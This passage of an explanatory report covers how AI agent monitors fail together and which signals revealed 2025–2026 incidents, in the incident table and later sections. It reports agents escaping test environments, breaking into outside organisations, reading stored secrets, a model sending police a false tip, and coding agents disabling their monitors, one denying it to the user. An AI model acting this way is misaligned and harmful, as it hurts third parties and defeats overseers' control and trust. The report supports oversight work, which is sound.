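These calculations no longer hold when the monitors share a cause of failure. For example, both might flag ordinary security work because it resembles an attack. Reliability engineers use a beta factor, β, for the share of failures with a common cause, an approach cited in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of combined checks on agents' actions. The chance that both monitors flag a normal case is then approximately

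β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The table applies this to the million sessions with 100 anomalies, assuming that the monitors detect anomalies independently. Only the cause of their false alarms varies.

| Alarm rule | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Either monitor, independent errors | 99 | about 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Both monitors, independent errors | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
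| Both monitors, 10% of false alarms share a cause | 81 | about 1,080 | 7% |
| Both monitors, all false alarms share a cause | 81 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms, but most of that improvement is lost if one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both monitors. If all the false alarms have such a cause, adding the second monitor only reduces the number of anomalies caught.

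Monitors that have nothing in common can still miss the same anomalies, because some anomalies are harder to detect than others. Suppose two monitors catch every easy anomaly and each independently misses 20% of the hard ones. If half of the anomalies are hard, each monitor misses 10% overall. Both miss the same anomaly in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2% of cases, twice the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

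Some evidence supports this explanation. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that differences in how easily the undefended model produced each harmful behaviour accounted for 71% of the association between the failures of different jailbreak defences.

Software engineers have encountered the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same pattern in programs written by twelve AI models. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

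Some pairs of AI monitors do miss requests almost independently of each other. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested pairs in which either monitor could raise an alarm, and capped each pair's false-positive rate at 1%. Of 344 requests that the monitors should have flagged, one pair missed 190, compared with 192 expected if their misses were independent. Another pair missed 163, compared with 149 expected.

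That comparison also shows why a combined monitor needs its own threshold. When each monitor in the second pair kept its original 1% threshold, the pair missed only 108 requests but flagged 1.8% of harmless ones. Much of the apparent benefit came from allowing more false alarms, which an operator could also do with a single monitor by lowering its threshold.

A second monitor may add little if it receives the same information as the first. Raghav required both the probe and a text monitor to flag a call before stopping an agent. Under the same limit on interrupted conversations, the best pair caught 9 of the 38 leaking conversations, while the probe alone caught 10. Raghav recommends sending alarms to a reviewer that has different information, such as one that checks the drafted reply before it goes out.

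*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) combined a more varied set of three signals (unusual activations, unusual text and tool errors) to detect agents that had quietly failed a task. The AUROC rose from 0.787 for activations alone to 0.813 for the combination. The 95% confidence interval for activations alone was 0.708 to 0.857, so the improvement could be due to chance.

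An operator can measure how much two monitors overlap by running both on the same cases and counting the mistakes they share. This takes much more data than testing each one separately. If neither monitor raises a false alarm on 299 normal cases, the operator can say with 95% confidence that each has a false-positive rate of at most 1%. To show that the joint rate is at most 0.01% without assuming independence, the operator would need about 30,000 normal cases in which the two monitors never raised a false alarm together.

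## Which signals revealed real incidents, and how quickly?

Since late 2025, AI developers and AISI have described several incidents in which agents did things nobody had authorised. In the table, the time to discovery runs from the first known activity until someone noticed it.

| Incident | What happened | First signal | Time to discovery | Silent or missing signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's ROME, published December 2025 | An agent in training used the company's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency | Firewall alerts | Unknown | Training curves |
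| Anthropic's security tests, from April 2026 | Models broke into the real systems of three organisations | Search of stored transcripts | Up to about three months | Live monitoring of the tests |
| German wiki, May–June 2026 | OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a public website | A moderator who noticed spam | 9 days | Any automated alarm |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI agents broke into a company that hosts AI models | At Hugging Face, its own security team; at OpenAI, an alert about OpenAI's own systems | At OpenAI, 8 days | OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors, which were not running |
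| Philadelphia, July 2026 | A Claude model sent police a false tip about a murder | Anthropic's own later discovery | 72 days | A spam filter stopped the tip, but the police remained unaware of it |
| AISI's security test, July 2026 | Agents targeted real people and organisations | Alert about a Tor connection | Up to 3 days | Live monitoring of the test |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | A model reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated | OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors | 15 minutes or less | None reported |

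AISI learned of its incident within days from a general network alert. Anthropic had readable transcripts of its incidents for up to three months before anyone searched them, so weak signals don't explain most of the long delays.

### Alerts from ordinary network security

*Let It Flow* reports that the firewall alerts about ROME were severe enough that the team held an urgent meeting early one morning. A log of the agent's tool calls might not have revealed the same activity. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), checking the destinations in such a log covers only connections made through tools that record them. The check would also miss GPU use for other work unless the agent started that work through a recorded tool.

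AISI's incident began on 25 July 2026, during a test of how well agents could attack a simulated network. On the morning of 28 July, security staff received an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and staff had ended every run within an hour of the alert.

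AISI had given the agents internet access, so most outside connections would have looked normal, but Tor traffic was still unusual. The alert led staff to one run, and they found the other affected runs by searching the transcripts of all 122 runs with software and by hand. They identified 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it.

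AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. A monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning could still reach the wrong conclusion. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the model's explanation would have let the attack continue, so it would need an independent record of which machines and people were real.

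### Earlier alerts before the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face incident began in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. In its technical report, OpenAI describes several earlier signs of trouble:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through an internal server, and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for open connections. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue.
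- On 5 July, an alert followed an outage of the same server. Staff found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and let security tests resume on 7 July.
- On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, the security tool flagged unusual requests involving the server's access rights. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37.

Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face published its own account of the intrusion on 16 July. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity on OpenAI's systems, and at first nobody connected it with the break-in. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI acknowledged in its first announcement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies made contact.

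The alert on 27 June came only a day after agents first took control of the internal server. But port sweeps are also expected in a hacking test, which may be why staff let this one continue. They had the right evidence but no baseline for distinguishing a permitted attack on a practice target from an attack on OpenAI's own equipment. Knowledge of the agents' messages also didn't reach the people who needed it. As late as 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the messages were.

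Even on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the test. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert.

OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors, which read an agent's reasoning and actions, were not running in these tests. The company had used them mainly on its internal coding agents. In October, it replayed the recorded behaviour through improved monitors. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that in the replay the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the actual break-in.

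This result is retrospective, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of it. The company improved the monitors after learning what had happened, so the incident was not a fresh test of them. OpenAI's timeline dates the agents' first contact with the internet after the rebuild to 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first break-in, so the 30 minutes are probably counted from a later escape on 9 July. A replay also can't show how staff would have responded to the warning, and they had let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

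### Evidence that nobody had checked

Anthropic found three incidents by searching 141,006 past test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, and had identified all three incidents by the next day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

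The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, so occasional spot checks could easily have missed all three incidents. Some of the evidence was plain to anyone who read the right run. Early in one run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

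Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. In one incident, a public software library's security systems removed a malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the package only from its own review. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and reported four incidents in total, according to TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

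Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, when the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The Philadelphia incident took almost as long to discover. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a police website suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

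Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. The police found it in their records only after that. The spam filter kept the tip from doing harm, but by sorting it with ordinary spam, it also removed the best chance that anyone would ask where the tip came from.

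In the German wiki incident, a person noticed the anomaly without knowing its cause. Agents that OpenAI had given web research tasks reached the site on 24 May, and a moderator began removing their posts as spam on 2 June. Their activity then grew to roughly 13,000 edits in a week. The activity stopped on 22 June, the day after internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in the site's logs. This timing suggests someone at the company had found out by then.

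TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* reports that no automated system detected the agents' activity. The public learned of it on 4 September, when four outside researchers published a record of about 18,000 posts, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. The people affected had noticed first, as users did with the bugs that degraded Claude in 2025.

### OpenAI's monitoring since July

OpenAI now uses activation probes to screen most monitored traffic. A language model reviews the cases the probes flag, along with a random 5% of the traffic they pass. If the language model finds a problem, an agent investigates it, and for sensitive work the system also checks network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person. Training runs for the most advanced models and traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents skip the probes and go directly to the language model.

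NDTV Profit, an Indian business news site, reports that during the September training run the system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. This is better evidence than the July replay because nobody knew in advance that there was an incident to find. But it is a single success, and OpenAI's description of the system gives no detection rates.

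The random 5% sample mainly helps OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss. It has a 5% chance of including any particular missed case, so it is unlikely to catch a one-off serious incident. If the reviewer found three missed cases in the sample, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed about 60, assuming the reviewer recognised every case it saw. Diario TI reports that OpenAI added the sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

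False alarms limit when the system can contact people. As of late October, only alerts from the most advanced training runs could reach staff at any hour. For other traffic, OpenAI sent such alerts only during working hours, and it had turned them off for its internal coding agents. In July's incident, the agents escaped on Thursday 9 July, so staff could have seen an alert on Friday, before the first break-in early on Saturday. If the agents had escaped a day later, an alert limited to working hours might have waited until Monday, by which time the break-in was almost over. OpenAI is working on an automatic pause that would take effect if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

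### When a lack of alerts means nothing

According to Reuters, two of OpenAI's own coding agents weakened the monitoring around their work on 3 and 6 October 2026. OpenAI said the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission" to weaken the safeguards. In the first case, the monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received the alerts. In the second, an agent removed the monitor from a piece of software and denied it when the user asked.

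Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI also described several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new program that was not monitored.

Someone watching for alerts would have seen the same thing in all these cases as on a day when nothing was wrong. How much a lack of alerts proves therefore depends on how likely it is that the monitor was working. Suppose a working monitor misses 10% of problems. If 10% of traffic never reaches it, the share of problems that produce no alert rises to

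0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19,

almost double. The 10% is a realistic figure. In a review described by Diario TI, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found that about 10% of the coding traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

The calculation assumes that gaps in monitoring are unrelated to misbehaviour. If agents that break rules are also more likely to disable their monitors, a larger share of the serious cases will produce no alert. The two October cases don't establish this tendency, and OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for them. It plans to test whether the agents misunderstood the purpose of the monitoring or tend to avoid it.

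Engineers usually handle this problem with a heartbeat, a message that a working system sends at regular intervals. A separate system raises an alarm if the message doesn't arrive. Similarly, the software in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which looks for unauthorised AI agents on company computers, writes a log entry after every scan, even if it finds nothing. A missing entry shows that someone has removed the software or that it has stopped working.

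The operator has to decide how many missing messages should trigger the alarm. Suppose 10,000 monitors each send a heartbeat every minute, and the network loses 1% of the messages at random. If three missing in a row trigger an alarm, the operator will learn of a silent monitor within about three minutes but will also get roughly

10,000 × 1,440 × 0.01³ ≈ 14

false alarms a day. Waiting for a fourth missing message would cut this to about one a week. Real losses tend to come in groups, because one network fault can silence many monitors together.

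A heartbeat would have helped in only some of the cases at OpenAI. It could have revealed the monitor's removal on 6 October if a system beyond the agent's control had been checking for the signal. On 3 October, the monitor was still running and would have kept sending heartbeats even though its alerts reached nobody. To catch that failure, an operator has to feed the monitor a harmless test case that should always raise an alarm and check that the alert reaches the people responsible. OpenAI's technical report includes a similar plan to test automatically whether its controls still work.

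Heartbeat checks miss programs that agents launch without monitoring, because those programs have no monitor to send a heartbeat. To find them, the operator can compare a list of all running programs with a list of active monitors and investigate any program that has no monitor. OpenAI plans to require evidence of adequate monitoring for each category of work and to automatically stop any work that lacks it.

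### What the sample leaves out

The table can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because it includes only incidents that someone discovered. It also underrepresents long discovery times. If an agent did something unauthorised in April 2026 and nobody has noticed, the incident has already gone undiscovered for more than seven months, but it can't appear in the table.

The list is also skewed towards behaviour that is visible from outside the model. In most of these cases an agent contacted a system outside its permitted environment, which shows up in network logs and other people's records. An agent that deliberately did poor work, or a model whose weights had changed, might leave no such evidence. None of the accounts identifies power readings or a model's self-report as the first signal of an incident. The probes probably didn't provide the first signal in September either, since they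 aren't used in the most advanced training runs.

Several of the incidents are closely connected. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, so the number of incidents that came to light in July partly reflects how hard companies were looking. All the incidents Anthropic found in its security tests came from environments built by the same partner. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for their security tests, so the results are a poor guide to how often similar incidents occur in commercial products.

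Most of the accounts come from the organisations responsible for the agents, and their first versions may be incomplete. OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its technical report, five weeks later, said that the alert had concerned other activity and that staff had let the test continue after an earlier warning. According to TNW, that report did not mention the German wiki, which became public only through outside researchers.

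eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* quotes OpenAI's view that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected AI behaviour, especially when it falls short of a conventional security breach. Without one, a company that searches its records thoroughly will report more incidents than a company that doesn't, even if their agents behave in exactly the same way.
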